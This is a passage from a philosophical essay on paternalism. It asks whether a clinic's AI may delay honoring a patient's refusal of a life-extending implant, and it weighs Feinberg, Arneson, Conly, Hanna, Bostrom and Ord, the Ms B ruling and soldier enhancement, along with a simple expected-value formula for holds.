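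The arbitrary line also matters less when the check is short. If a refusal just below the line leads only to two questions and a short wait, putting the line in slightly the wrong place does little harm. A clinic that wanted a month's hold would owe Ruth a much better explanation of why the line falls where it does.

Grill recommends that opponents of paternalism drop the sharp line between voluntary and involuntary choices and give a person's good more weight as her choice becomes less voluntary. This complicates their theory and requires them to give her good more weight than they would like. A clinic could ask one question when there is a faint sign that a refusal is not voluntary, and several when the sign is strong. Szerletics suggests that support can be an alternative to soft paternalism, because other people can affect how well someone decides. Ruth might understand the trials after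 talking to a friend who is a nurse, and then the AI would not have to judge her capacity.

### Soft reasons for hard restrictions

Feinberg believed he could do without hard paternalism because soft paternalism could justify every reasonable restriction on conduct that affects only oneself. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, argues that this seems to work only because Feinberg strained to find soft-paternalist reasons for restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

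An example Arneson discusses shows how the stretching might happen. Suppose a law requires people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. A Feinberg-style argument for it is that some people would otherwise thoughtlessly wear clothes that make them look like deer. The law protects them, and restricts those who knowingly take the risk only as a side effect. Arneson then supposes that everyone knows the danger, that insurance covers the injuries, and that the hunters feel no guilt about accidents. He still thinks the law is sensible, because it protects reckless walkers from their own choices.

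A clinic could defend a standard one-week hold with the same argument, that a few refusals rest on mistakes and everyone else has to wait as a side effect. We can test this as Arneson tested the law. Suppose the AI establishes within a minute that Ruth's refusal is informed and free. If the clinic still wants her to wait the week, its reason cannot be to check that her refusal is voluntary.

Pope's criticism doesn't apply to every hold. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, calls soft paternalism morally uncontroversial, and wants writers to say which kind they mean so that nobody accepts hard paternalism thinking it is soft. An AI that starts a check because Ruth has said something false about the drug, and ends it when she understands the facts, doesn't need to stretch the definition of soft paternalism.

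### Checking acceptances as well as refusals

Suppose the AI questions Ruth because her refusal is based on the cancer story. Her neighbour accepts because he believes the implant will give him thirty more years, and the AI books his operation without questioning him. Both are mistaken about a fact that matters to them. If the AI checks only the people who refuse, the clinic seems to want people to accept and to be using voluntariness as an excuse.

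Feinberg's theory provides a partial defence of the clinic, though he did not discuss one like it. Feinberg saw no reason to stop a drunk from walking home along a safe street, because he thought even a substantially nonvoluntary choice deserves protection unless we have good reason to think it dangerous. On The Victorian Web, Ten likewise says that weak paternalism justifies interference only when the decision is defective and the consequence is harmful. So a soft paternalist can openly admit that outcomes help determine which choices to check. If refusing were much more dangerous than accepting, the clinic could check refusals more often without bad faith.

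But accepting the implant looks at least as dangerous as refusing it. The neighbour faces surgery and then years of exposure to a drug whose side effects might take decades to appear. A mistaken refusal does Ruth almost no harm if she discovers the mistake within a month. By Feinberg's own scale, the neighbour's choice should have to be more voluntary than hers.

The clinic may reply that the surgeon will correct the neighbour's mistake when getting his informed consent before the operation. In that case, the clinic could treat them equally by having a conversation of similar length with Ruth. It would still be treating them unequally if it held her decision for a week and did not hold his.

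Removing the implant also involves an operation and ends the benefit, so some check on a request for removal is reasonable. A fair comparison is a patient who wants an equally risky operation that the clinic favours, such as exchanging the implant for a newer model. If the clinic gives that patient a date after one conversation, it should do the same for Ruth.

A clinic could look for this bias in its own records. Among people who showed the same sign that their choice might not be voluntary, such as a false belief about the drug, it could compare how often the AI checked those who accepted and those who refused, and how long it kept each group waiting. If the AI checked refusals more often or delayed them longer, and the dangers of refusing did not explain the difference, the clinic would have good evidence that the checks were serving to change people's answers.

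## The view that longer delay is justified by the refuser's own good

Under Feinberg's rule, a clinic would be cheating if it used its checks to change people's answers. A hard paternalist would object only if the clinic hid that purpose. On this view, if Ruth would be much better off with ten more years, the AI may delay accepting her refusal in the hope that she changes her mind, and may openly say so. It may continue the delay even after establishing that she knows the facts and means what she says.

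The main defenders of this kind of view, Richard Arneson, Sarah Conly and Jason Hanna, wrote about suicide, cigarettes and motorcycle helmets. Applying their arguments to someone who turns down an improvement takes an extra step.

### A small interference and a large loss

Arneson starts by noting that every right covers trivial matters as well as grave ones. A woman's right to her property protects both her house and a spare shirt button, though stealing the button would hardly harm her. Violations of the right against paternalism also range from trivial to grave. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice both override people for their own good, but the seat-belt law leaves them free to make almost all their own choices. He would therefore weigh each interference against the loss it prevents rather than treat the right as absolute.

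Holding Ruth's first refusal for a month interferes with her about as little as possible. On Arneson's reasoning, the AI may weigh this interference against the chance that she will change her mind and live ten years longer. Holding a request for removal for a month interferes more, so the expected gain would have to be larger.

Feinberg ruled out this kind of weighing in *Harm to Self*, but Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, records that by 1988 Feinberg thought it too extreme to give paternalistic reasons no weight at all. He still believed that they rarely, if ever, outweighed a person's autonomy.

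Arneson's most vivid example is Tom, whom he calls the Pouting Young Adult. Tom decides to kill himself after a disappointment, perhaps because he lost a job he wanted or because someone else adopted the rabbit he had picked out at an animal shelter. He is not ill or deceived, and he knows he would soon get over it but has no interest in doing so. Under Feinberg's theory, once a check shows that Tom's choice is voluntary enough, everyone has to let him go ahead. Arneson thinks a theory with this implication is badly wrong. In his view, people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives, for themselves or for others, and coercion may be justified against someone who egregiously fails in that duty.

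Ruth is not failing in that duty. She may do a great deal with the thirty years she expects to have, and Arneson thinks coercion is wrong when a person comes close enough to living well. He also holds that the duty fades in extreme old age, as infirmity and the approach of death make continued life less valuable. An enthusiast could reply that the implant postpones infirmity, so the extra years would be better than the ones very old people have now, but a larger benefit does not give Ruth a duty to accept it. Arneson's weighing of interference against loss therefore applies to her much better than his example of Tom does.

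Arneson also argues from fairness. People who choose badly could gain much more from paternalism than people who choose well, and they tend to be worse off already. He suggests that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". If enhancements become common, people who refuse them through poor reasoning could fall further behind, and a standard delay might help them most. But the clinic would first have to tell a bad choice from an unusual one, and it disagrees with Ruth about how to do that.

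The same weighing could also justify more than delay. If ten extra years can justify a month's hold, a hundred might seem to justify fitting the implant by force. Arneson can answer that forced surgery is a far graver interference than a wait. But that answer works only if the gravity of the interference outweighs the benefits of enhancement, and those benefits may grow.

### Mistakes that survive a warning

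Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, begins with a case closer to Mill's bridge. She imagines that the man next to her is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he didn't believe her she would grab his arm anyway, because he is making a terrible mistake and a warning he doesn't believe won't correct it. On the strict view of Ruth's case, Conly could do nothing more after warning him.

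Most people accept that we may stop someone who does not know the facts, as Mill allowed at the bridge. Conly asks why we may not also stop someone who knows the facts but reasons badly, since she thinks the two cases differ only in degree. Smokers know that cigarettes are dangerous, but they give too little weight to the future, or reason that since the first ten cigarettes did no harm, ten more years of smoking won't either. Some motorcyclists know the risks of riding without a helmet but have never vividly imagined the injury, so they only "sort of know". Ruth may sort of know what it is like to be frail at eighty. Conly concludes that we should decide whether to interfere by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks, and that no area of choice is exempt in principle.

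Conly's argument helps the clinic less than it seems to. She wants elected governments to interfere through laws, because she thinks it would be chaotic and inefficient for individuals to correct each other. She also wants to correct only the means people choose, not their ends, as Ben-Moshe points out in *Internal and External Paternalism*. Conly's reasoning therefore applies if Ruth wants to meet her great-grandchildren and refuses the implant because she has misunderstood the odds, but it gives the AI nothing to correct if Ruth does not want the extra years.

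Hanna's book *In Our Best Interest* (2018) goes further. Its central claim, quoted in Andrew Cohen's review, is that the prospect of advancing some of a person's interests is "always a valid reason" to intervene. Hanna adds that intervening is permissible when it serves the person's best interest overall and wrongs nobody else.

Hanna also attacks the middle position. Feinberg thought the state should not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but could require them to take a safety course before deciding for themselves. Hanna asks what justifies the course for a rider who doesn't want to take it. If her own good justifies it, Feinberg has accepted the kind of reason he claimed to reject. If her good can't justify it, the course wrongly restricts her freedom to set the conditions under which she chooses.

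The same problem arises if Ruth says she does not want to answer questions and the AI delays accepting her refusal until she answers them. A soft paternalist can avoid this problem by honoring the refusal of anyone who declines the check, but the check then protects only people who cooperate with it.

One objection is that a clinic with implants to sell would abuse any permission to delay. Hanna replies that worries of this sort count against bad paternalism, just as evidence of racial bias in drug laws counts against biased drug laws. That is a fair philosophical reply, but a real clinic still has to decide what to let its AI do while profiting from the answer.

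### A loss thirty years away

Urgency determines whether there is time for a warning, but not how much a person stands to lose. Conly notes that people accept seat-belt laws because the harm they prevent is severe and immediate. She asks why an equally severe harm that comes later, such as cancer from a carcinogen, should count for less.

Ageing is the extreme case of a late harm. It will not kill Ruth for decades, but it is almost certain to kill her if nothing else does first. A defender of longer delay could say that the calm of the clinic makes the loss seem smaller than it is. If Ruth were about to swallow something that would take ten years off the end of her life, few people would call the harm minor just because she would feel nothing until she was eighty.

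But this argument conflates the danger of ageing with the danger of refusing the implant. Ageing will almost certainly kill Ruth with or without the implant. By refusing, she gives up only a chance of dying later, and Mill left people to judge mere chances for themselves.

The defender can add that waiting does little harm when nothing is urgent. But for the same reason, honoring Ruth's refusal today and letting her come back also does little harm.

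A good reply is that people often don't come back. Conly describes research on company pensions that found employees tend to stay in a plan when the company enrols them automatically, but tend not to join when they have to ask, even though joining is clearly better for them. She blames procrastination. Ruth could lose half the benefit of the implant by waiting ten years, even though it wouldn't be urgent to act on any single day.

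This is a real danger, but a hold does nothing about it, because Ruth can procrastinate during a hold as easily as after a refusal. A reminder would help more. The AI could honor her refusal and ask whether she would like to hear from the clinic in a year. Unlike the employees, she has also made a decision and told someone.

### Would ten years fewer be better?

Some defenders of enhancement think many refusals come from status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they describe, researchers offered California electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group,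 58.3 percent preferred their own service, and 5.8 percent wanted the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she says no to both, she must believe that the present amount is about the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because only a few possible amounts can be better than those on either side of them, so she owes us a reason for thinking that the present amount is one of them. Bostrom and Ord work mainly with intelligence, but *reversal test*, an entry on the website LessWrong, applies the test to lifespan.

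Suppose Ruth expects to live to eighty-five, and the implant would let her live to ninety-five. She says the extra years would be bad because she would get bored and outlive her friends. The AI asks whether she would take a safe drug that shortened her life to seventy-five years. She is horrified. But boredom and the loss of friends are also reasons to prefer seventy-five to eighty-five. Something must outweigh those reasons up to eighty-five, and she has not explained why it would stop outweighing them after that.

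She may explain that her husband is her age and she does not want a long widowhood. Or perhaps she dislikes the thought of a device under her skin, not the extra years, in which case the question about a shorter life does not address her objection. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify preferring the status quo, and that it is hard to prove anyone biased.

Bostrom and Ord were also making a different kind of judgment, about whether enhancing intelligence would have good consequences overall. They said that their concern was ethics, not prudence. The difference matters in another experiment they describe, in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, and that this need not be irrational. Ruth is choosing for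 herself, as the students were, so her attachment to the life she expects can be a good reason for her choice.

The mug experiment also shows that a general bias reveals little about one person. The researchers gave out the gifts at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked better. Of every hundred students, about ninety kept their gift, and roughly fifty of those would have chosen it anyway. Even if status quo bias is common among people who refuse implants, the AI cannot conclude that Ruth's refusal is a mistake. Failing the test suggests that she has not given all her reasons, which might justify a question but hardly a month's delay.

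If Ruth has had the implant for three years, keeping it is the status quo. Any status quo bias would then push her towards leaving it in, so she has overcome that bias by asking for its removal. The clinic can't use the reversal test to cast doubt on her request.

### Refusing a gain in autonomy

Ruth's drug slows ageing and does not affect her mind. Suppose the clinic also offers an implant that improves reasoning, and she refuses that too. A hard paternalist might say that respect for her autonomy is a poor reason to accept this refusal, since the implant would make her more autonomous.

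The main premise comes from Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), who argue in *Autonomy and Enhancement* that better reasoning will usually make a person more autonomous, though autonomy involves more than reasoning. Some philosophers think autonomy requires a person's desires to fit the desires she wants to have, while others stress understanding and independence, or a unified plan of life. They argue that reasoning matters on all these accounts. An addict who wishes she did not want the drug has to notice the conflict before she can resolve it, and nobody can plan a life well without grasping the relevant facts. Familiar violations of autonomy, such as deception and brainwashing, also work by damaging a person's ability to reason.

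Schaefer and colleagues were answering critics who feared that enhancement would reduce people's autonomy. Their argument gives Ruth a reason to accept the implant, but letting someone else delay her refusal requires a further premise, which Feinberg rejected. Pope reports that Feinberg counted a person's future freedom as part of her own good, like her health or her money, and held that none of these could override her right to decide.

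If Ruth's reasoning is too weak for the AI to accept her refusal, it is also too weak for the AI to accept her consent. The same would be true of every patient without the implant, so the clinic could never fit one.

### Being glad of it later

People sometimes thank those who overrode them. In *Should paramedics ever accept patients’ refusal of treatment or further assessment?* (2013), Nordby describes a young woman who had severe chest pains at an airport gate. She refused to let the paramedics record her heart activity because her plane left in 45 minutes and she thought her career depended on a meeting that day. When she still refused after they explained the danger, one of them asked whether her career mattered more to her than her two small children, and whether she was willing to leave them orphans. She gave in, unhappily, and missed the flight.

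Two months later she wrote to thank the crew. She said that at the airport she had "lost touch with myself". She thought they had been right to press her, given what they knew, although further tests had found nothing wrong with her heart.

Nordby recommends that paramedics ask themselves whether a patient will later be glad of the pressure. But he denies that this patient's gratitude justified it. The crew had good reason to doubt that she was thinking clearly, and the danger might have been grave and immediate. He says they would have been entitled to press her even if she had never changed her mind. He also says that doubt about a patient's judgment is not enough when little is at stake. A hard paternalist wants to delay Ruth's refusal after doubt about her judgment has gone, so this case does not support him and better illustrates Feinberg's view.

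We also know about this patient because she wrote in. Someone who resented the remark about orphans might have complained, or said nothing. If a clinic wanted to use gratitude as evidence, it would have to ask everyone whose refusal it had delayed, including those who still refused.

Dax Cowart's case shows that a person can be glad of an outcome without approving of how it came about. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and burned most of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and much of the use of his hands. He begged his doctors to stop the agonizing treatment and let him die, and a psychiatrist judged him competent, but the treatment went on. Cowart later became a lawyer and said he was glad to be alive, but he maintained that his doctors should have honored his refusal.

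This is consistent, just as someone can be glad of the job she found after an unfair dismissal and still think the dismissal was unfair. A hard paternalist may answer that his case never depended on Cowart's approval, because the doctors' aim was to give Cowart a good life and he had one. But then Cowart's gratitude is only evidence that things turned out well, and cannot count as retroactive permission. Arneson, who defends hard paternalism, agrees that a person's later endorsement does not turn hard paternalism into soft paternalism.

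### When the enhancement changes the judge

Later gratitude is even weaker evidence when the treatment affects the person's judgment. Suppose the implant also lifts Ruth's mood, so that three years later she is delighted with most things, including the implant.

Ben-Moshe argues that paternalism is easier to justify when it follows values the person could come to accept by deliberating from her present views than when she could accept them only after a "nonrational conversion", such as a blow to the head. Gratitude produced by a mood implant looks like the result of such a conversion.

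The implant that improves reasoning is a harder case, since it works by making Ruth deliberate better. One test is whether Ruth with the implant could explain her new reasons to Ruth without it. If she could, someone who already has the implant can explain those reasons to her now, and she can decide without delay. If nobody can explain them, she cannot tell whether they are insights or side effects of the implant, and it is sensible of her not to take them on trust.

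Ruth may also end up content either way. At eighty she might be thankful for the implant, or thankful that she refused it and grew old in the usual way. If she would approve of whichever life she had led, her approval cannot show which choice was better.

Ben-Moshe's own example best supports waiting longer than a check requires. Mr R., paralysed in a riding accident, asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He is fully competent, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that he is not himself. Ben-Moshe thinks delay is easier to justify here because it protects values that may be Mr R.'s own. But if Mr R. talks it through over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants.

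If Ruth had said for twenty years that she wanted to live as long as she could, and then refused the implant a week after her husband's funeral, the AI would have a similar reason to wait, but only because of what she had said before.

### Refusals that do not depend on a forecast

Most of these arguments assume that a refusal rests on a prediction that could be wrong. But Ruth may predict the effects of the implant correctly and still refuse. She may think each generation should make room for the next, or her religion may forbid the device, and better estimates of the benefit would not change either reason.

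Arneson can reply that values may be mistaken too, since he thinks a good life consists in achieving things that are really worthwhile, whatever a person wants. He may be right, but to act on that, the AI would have to know that ten more years would be better for Ruth than the life she values, which is much harder to know than that antifreeze is poison.

Cohen makes a related objection to Hanna. Some people want to make their own decisions even when they decide badly. A smoker may not want cancer, and may even want to quit, but may reasonably prefer a world in which he is free to smoke and suffer for it. Such a person can say that a gain in her welfare gives others no reason at all to interfere without her consent. If Ruth feels this way, the delay deprives her of something she values even if she ends up accepting the implant.

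Some hard paternalists would also reject most delays of this kind. Pope defends hard paternalism only when there is strong evidence that it meets a demanding list of conditions. The interference must protect the person from significant harm, be very likely to work, and prevent more harm than it causes. The person's interest in making the choice herself must be weak or irrational. There must be no morally better alternative that restricts her less, and the interference must go no further than necessary.

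Ruth has a strong interest in deciding what goes into her body, and the clinic has not shown that it is irrational. The clinic also cannot assume that a delay would work, since that depends on whether waiting changes people's minds. Honoring her refusal and leaving the offer open would be less restrictive. Even at sixty-nine, when she is about to lose the chance for good, the clinic can give her until her seventieth birthday to change her mind without imposing a hold.

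## What a hold does to the person who refused

The passer-by at the bridge stops a man who is already walking and would otherwise step onto the weak planks. When Ruth turns down the implant, the AI honors her answer by doing nothing, so a hold does not stop her from doing anything. Its effect on her depends on what happens to her body while the AI waits. A hold may pause the procedure until the AI treats her answer as settled, or it may let the procedure continue, so that she undergoes what she refused during the wait.

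### Declining an open offer

If Ruth declines an open offer of an implant and the AI holds her answer for a week, she still goes without the implant all week, as she asked, because there is no procedure to pause. The clinic keeps her file open and may send her a message or two.

This hold also achieves very little. If she changes her mind on the fifth day, she can accept whether or not her refusal was on hold. The hold only lets the clinic keep treating her as undecided after she has refused.

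A hold on an open offer is harmless only if Ruth's refusal stands when she says nothing more. Suppose the clinic's AI writes that it will book her operation unless she confirms her refusal within seven days. If she is on a walking holiday and never sees the message, she will come home to a date for surgery she has already refused.

### Opting out of a default

Suppose instead that Ruth's health plan gives every member the implant at fifty-five unless they opt out. Her operation is scheduled for Thursday, and on Monday she tells the AI she does not want it. The AI holds her answer for seven days. If the clinic freezes the booking, she is in the same position as someone who declined an open offer. If the booking stays in place, a surgeon operates on her three days after she said no.

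At that point the clinic has overruled her, even if it calls this a delay. The England and Wales High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a judgment about a patient who refused a ventilator, quotes an earlier judge's remark that any invasion of another person's body is "potentially both a crime and a tort". Surgery is usually lawful only if the patient consents. A default cannot count as consent from someone who has refused, though it may save willing people some paperwork.

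The AI should therefore cancel the operation first and then ask Ruth what she meant. If she only meant to move her appointment, the clinic wastes an hour of theatre time and she waits for another date. But if the clinic operates and then learns that she meant what she said, she needs a second operation to undo the first.

### Asking for removal

Once Ruth has the implant, delay no longer leaves her alone, because the drug keeps acting on her. The case of Ms B shows how long such a delay can last when everyone involved means well.

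In February 2001, a malformation of blood vessels in her spinal cord left Ms B paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She was in her early forties and had managed social workers. An operation in March let her move her head and speak, but did little else, and she asked her doctors to switch the ventilator off. On 5 April her solicitors gave the hospital formal instructions. Two psychiatrists found that she had the capacity to decide, and the staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. On 12 April one psychiatrist changed her report, the other did the same, and the hospital called off the preparations.

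On 8 August an independent psychiatrist found Ms B competent. The hospital accepted this but kept ventilating her, because her doctors could not bring themselves to stop. One said she felt she was being asked to kill her patient. In November the hospital offered to reduce the ventilator's support over about three weeks, without painkillers. Ms B refused, expecting a slow and painful death, and in January 2002 she went to court. On 22 March the judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, ruled that Ms B had been competent since 8 August and that the hospital trust had treated her unlawfully for the seven and a half months since then.

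The judge awarded a small sum in damages to mark the wrong. Stauch's *Comment on Re B* gives the amount as £100, and The Independent's *Miss B* reports a further £55,000 in agreed costs. The Independent's *Diane Pretty loses case, while Miss B 'dies with dignity'* reports that the Department of Health announced the following month that Miss B had died in her sleep after coming off the ventilator at her request.

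The ruling permits one kind of hold, for cases where doctors doubt that a patient has capacity. They should settle the question as soon as possible, and meanwhile they may treat her in what they judge to be her best interests. This resembles Feinberg's temporary check, and it applies even when the patient is receiving the treatment she refused. But once nobody disputes her capacity and she has the relevant information, the doctors must respect her refusal, and her best interests become, in the judge's word, "irrelevant". Doctors who cannot carry out her wishes must find others who will. Stauch infers that the law tolerates continued treatment during a transfer, provided the hospital arranges the transfer reasonably quickly. By analogy, Ruth may have to wait for a willing surgeon, but not for the clinic's approval.

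The ruling applies differently to Ruth because she can live without her implant. Ms B would almost certainly have died if the doctors had stopped her ventilator during the check. If the clinic can switch off Ruth's implant remotely, it can stop the drug today and ask its questions before anyone operates. If her request turns out to be a mistake, the clinic can switch the drug back on, and she will have missed a few days of it. The clinic would therefore be justified in pausing Ruth's treatment during a check, even though Ms B's doctors were justified in continuing hers.

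Stauch also explains why the law would treat switching off a ventilator as an omission, even though someone has to press the switch. The doctors started the treatment, so by switching it off they stop providing it. On that reasoning, switching off the implant leaves Ruth alone. Removing it goes further because it requires surgery, and Ruth must consent to that as she would to any other operation.

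#### Trying it first

A spinal surgeon told the court that Ms B could not make an informed decision until she had experienced rehabilitation and life outside hospital, which might take two years. He had known patients who wanted to die soon after their injuries and were later grateful that doctors had ignored them, though no patient in his published study had gone home still needing a ventilator. The judge thought that trying rehabilitation was probably excellent advice for most paralysed patients. But she rejected the idea that Ms B had to try it before she could refuse it, because such a requirement would take away her right to decide whether to go to rehabilitation.

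The clinic could make the same demand of Ruth by saying that nobody can turn down slower ageing without having felt it. Everyone would then have to accept the implant before they could refuse it.

#### What people do while they wait

After the hospital called off its preparations, two doctors noted that Ms B said she was relieved the ventilator was still on. In May she agreed to try rehabilitation. The trust's lawyer later presented some of her conduct as signs of ambivalence. Ms B explained that she had been relieved to escape the goodbyes, and that she had considered rehabilitation only while the doctors thought her incapable of choosing. The judge believed her. If Ruth seems cheerful while her request is on hold, the AI should not assume she has changed her mind, because she may be making the best of a situation she cannot change.

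Stauch notes that English judges have often said a competent patient may refuse treatment for no reason at all, yet the court examined Ms B's reasons at length before finding her competent. Stauch suspects that, in practice, a patient who refuses life-saving treatment without giving a reason may not be found competent. Similarly, a check on Ruth could mean that she has to persuade the clinic to do something she was entitled to without argument. The clinic would have less excuse than the hospital, because English law, like Feinberg's sliding scale, demands more capacity for graver decisions, and Ruth will not die if she has the implant removed.

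### Refusing for good

Some refusals permanently remove the option. Suppose the implant works only with irreplaceable cells that the clinic took from Ruth when she was thirty, and she asks the clinic to destroy them. A hold would preserve the cells, while honoring her refusal would destroy them.

The AI can act on part of her request immediately, cancelling every plan that involves her body, and delay only the destruction of her cells for a day or two while it makes sure she knows they are irreplaceable. The delay does her very little harm unless she objects to the clinic keeping her cells at all, in which case every extra day prolongs what she objected to.

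Ruth may also want to bind herself. Perhaps she worries that at sixty-five she will be frightened of dying and give in, so she tells the AI to turn her away if she ever asks for the implant. In *On Liberty*, Mill agreed that neither law nor public opinion should enforce a far more extreme commitment, a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery.

Mill reasoned that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty. A person's choice is also evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself into slavery gives up every later choice. If he is still a slave in ten years, that does not show that he wants to be one, because he cannot leave. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that he "should be free not to be free".

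Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery doesn't apply to Ruth's refusal, though an enthusiast for longer life might use it against any permanent refusal. By giving up ten years, Ruth does give up every choice she would have made in them. But a slave loses his freedom because somebody else commands him. Nobody gains any power over Ruth, and she goes on making her own decisions until she dies. Mill also accepted that ordinary life continually requires people to agree to some limits on their freedom. If giving up future choices were enough to make a decision like slavery, the same objection would apply to deciding never to have children.

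The passage does count against enforcing Ruth's instruction to turn her away. If she asks for the implant at sixty-five and the AI refuses because of what she said ten years earlier, it holds her to an agreement she cannot leave. The AI could instead promise never to raise the subject again, which would restrict the clinic but leave her free to ask.

### A soldier under orders

A soldier cannot leave the army at will, as Ruth can leave the clinic. Latheef and Henschke (2020), in *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?*, consider devices that might improve a soldier's attention, memory and judgment. One is a headset that passes a weak electric current through the scalp, which the US Navy has tested on its special forces. They conclude that an army could compel a soldier to accept such a device if it is non-invasive and not permanent, and serves to improve her decisions.

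Latheef and Henschke compare the headset to a weapon. Suppose two weapons work equally well against the enemy, but one is much less likely to kill civilians. A soldier ought to use the safer one even if she is more comfortable with the other. If a headset made her less likely to shoot the wrong person, she would have a similar reason to wear it. They add that volunteers know when they enlist that they will have to follow orders.

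The weapon argument is about protecting other people, so Mill's harm principle could allow it, but it gives nobody a reason to override Ruth. Latheef and Henschke also consider an argument closer to Ruth's case, that a soldier owes the enhancement to her future self. They reject it because she and her future self are the same person, so her refusal deprives nobody else. They also doubt that present devices would improve her enough that her future self should have authority over her now.

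They do not discuss holds, but their case shows how an institution can make a hold much harsher. Suppose a soldier refuses the headset on Monday, the mission is on Friday, and a review of her objection takes a month. If the order stands in the meantime, she wears the headset on the mission and her refusal achieves nothing. If the army freezes the order, she does not have to wear the headset but may lose her place on the mission. In 2003 about forty Australian servicemen and women refused anthrax vaccinations on their way to the Middle East, and the military ordered them home without disciplining them.

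The wait may also expose her to pressure. Latheef and Henschke regard soldiers as a vulnerable group because the army trains them to obey and they fear letting their comrades down. Her commander and her unit will probably know that she has refused, and a month's hold gives them a month to press her to change her mind. An employee who turned down an enhancement offered through her workplace could face similar pressure.

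Latheef and Henschke attach many conditions to their conclusion. The device would have to work reliably, and they note that a few people have had blackouts or seizures after this kind of stimulation. Their argument is weaker for conscripts, and for people who enlisted because they were poor and had few other choices. They also hold that a soldier keeps some right to refuse.

Much of Latheef and Henschke's case depends on the soldier being able to take the headset off. In a note, they say the right to conscientious objection is weak because the devices are non-invasive and potentially reversible. They also deny that enlisting is like selling oneself into slavery, since military service typically ends, but they acknowledge that enhancements can outlast that service.

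### Which choice is harder to undo

If Ruth declines an open offer today, she can still accept it tomorrow. Since a ten-year wait would halve the benefit, waiting a month would take about fifteen days off the end of her life if the loss builds up evenly. But once she has had the operation, reversing it would require more surgery, and she may not get back the body she had before.

More ambitious enhancements may be even harder to reverse. Shook and Giordano, in *Super Soldiers or Social Burden?*, warn that completely reversing a dramatic enhancement, such as a brain-computer link, could damage a person more than installing it did. *No Longer "Super"* argues that deactivating or removing a soldier's device could harm her identity and autonomy, among other things. An army that enhances soldiers may therefore have to care for them long after they leave, and *Soldier Enhancement, Consent, and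 Long-Term Care* (2025) lists consent and such care among the main ethical issues.

The case for delay is therefore often stronger when someone accepts than when she refuses. By declining an open offer, Ruth has in effect put the operation on hold herself, and she can change her mind whenever she likes. If she accepted, waiting a few days before the operation would give her a last chance to catch a mistake while she could still correct it easily.

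Mill's point about evidence supports this. If Ruth keeps an implant that she could easily have had taken out, that suggests she is content with it, but if nobody can remove it safely, her still having it is no evidence of what she wants. A clinic that fits permanent devices loses its best way of finding out whether its patients regret them.

The asymmetry does not hold for every refusal. If a surgeon takes the implant out, Ruth needs another operation to get it back, so a request for removal deserves about as much care as an acceptance. A request to destroy her cells deserves more care, because nobody can reverse the destruction.

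### Working out whether a hold pays

Someone who judges a hold by its results can put these differences into a simple calculation. A hold pays if

p × q × (1 − r) × L > the cost of the hold.

Here p is the chance that the refusal is a mistake, q is the chance that the hold reveals the mistake, r is the chance that the person would have corrected it later anyway, and L is what she loses if nobody corrects it. The loss and the cost have to be in the same units.

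In an invented example, one refusal in ten is a mistake, a hold reveals three in ten of those mistakes, the loss from a mistake is 1,000, and the burden of the hold is 3. If the offer stays open and 95 percent of mistaken refusers would come back anyway (r = 0.95), the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1.5, half the burden. If the refusal closes the option for good, r is zero and the gain is 30, ten times the burden. The hold breaks even when 90 percent of mistaken refusers would correct the mistake themselves.

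The same formula works for acceptances. Suppose one acceptance in ten is a mistake, but only a fifth of the people who make it could later undo it without lasting harm. The gain from a hold is then 24, sixteen times the gain from holding a refusal of an open offer. When the request is for removal, the harm done by the hold changes too. If the drug makes Ruth miserable, the harm from a week's hold might be 40, which would exceed the gain even if she could never get the implant back.

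The calculation overstates the benefit of holds because it includes mistakes that an immediate warning would have caught. If a warning catches five of every six mistakes that a hold would reveal, the gain of 30 falls to 5. Experiments would be needed to measure how many mistakes waiting itself reveals.

The formula also leaves out people who were right to refuse but give in during the hold. Suppose one in a hundred of those who were right to refuse gives in, and each loses 1,000 by accepting. Nine refusals in ten were right, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 9. That is six times the gain of 1.5 and almost a third of the gain of 30.

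The calculation is hardly necessary at Mill's bridge. The man almost certainly does not know that the planks will give way, so p might be 0.99. Telling him will reveal the mistake, and he cannot correct it once he has fallen. Even if his life counts for only 1,000, grabbing him gains 990 and delays him by a few seconds. Someone can approve of grabbing him and still reject a hold that gains 1.5.

The formula cannot settle the dispute between soft and hard paternalists, because they disagree about what counts as a mistake. A hard paternalist who also counts well-informed refusals as mistakes could raise p from 0.1 to 0.9. That would raise the gain from holding an open-offer refusal from 1.5 to 13.5, even though nobody had learned anything new about her.

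A soft paternalist can still use the formula to decide when to check. If Ruth says that the drug causes cancer, the chance that her refusal is a mistake might rise to 0.6, and the gain from a hold to 9. A short check is then worthwhile even though she could change her mind later, but it isn't worthwhile without such a sign of a mistake.

The strict view rejects these sums altogether, partly because only Ruth can supply L. The AI cannot learn from the trials what ten more years are worth to her. Even if it knew, Groll would say it has no business weighing her good once she has refused. Adding a large penalty for overriding her would not meet this objection, because a large enough benefit would always outweigh the penalty.

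Mill was a utilitarian, so his followers cannot object to all adding up of benefits and harms. They can say that we should do it when choosing a general rule, not when dealing with each person. If clinics may hold a refusal whenever their own estimates favour a hold, they can get the answer they want by setting p and L high.

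## Whether waiting leads to better decisions

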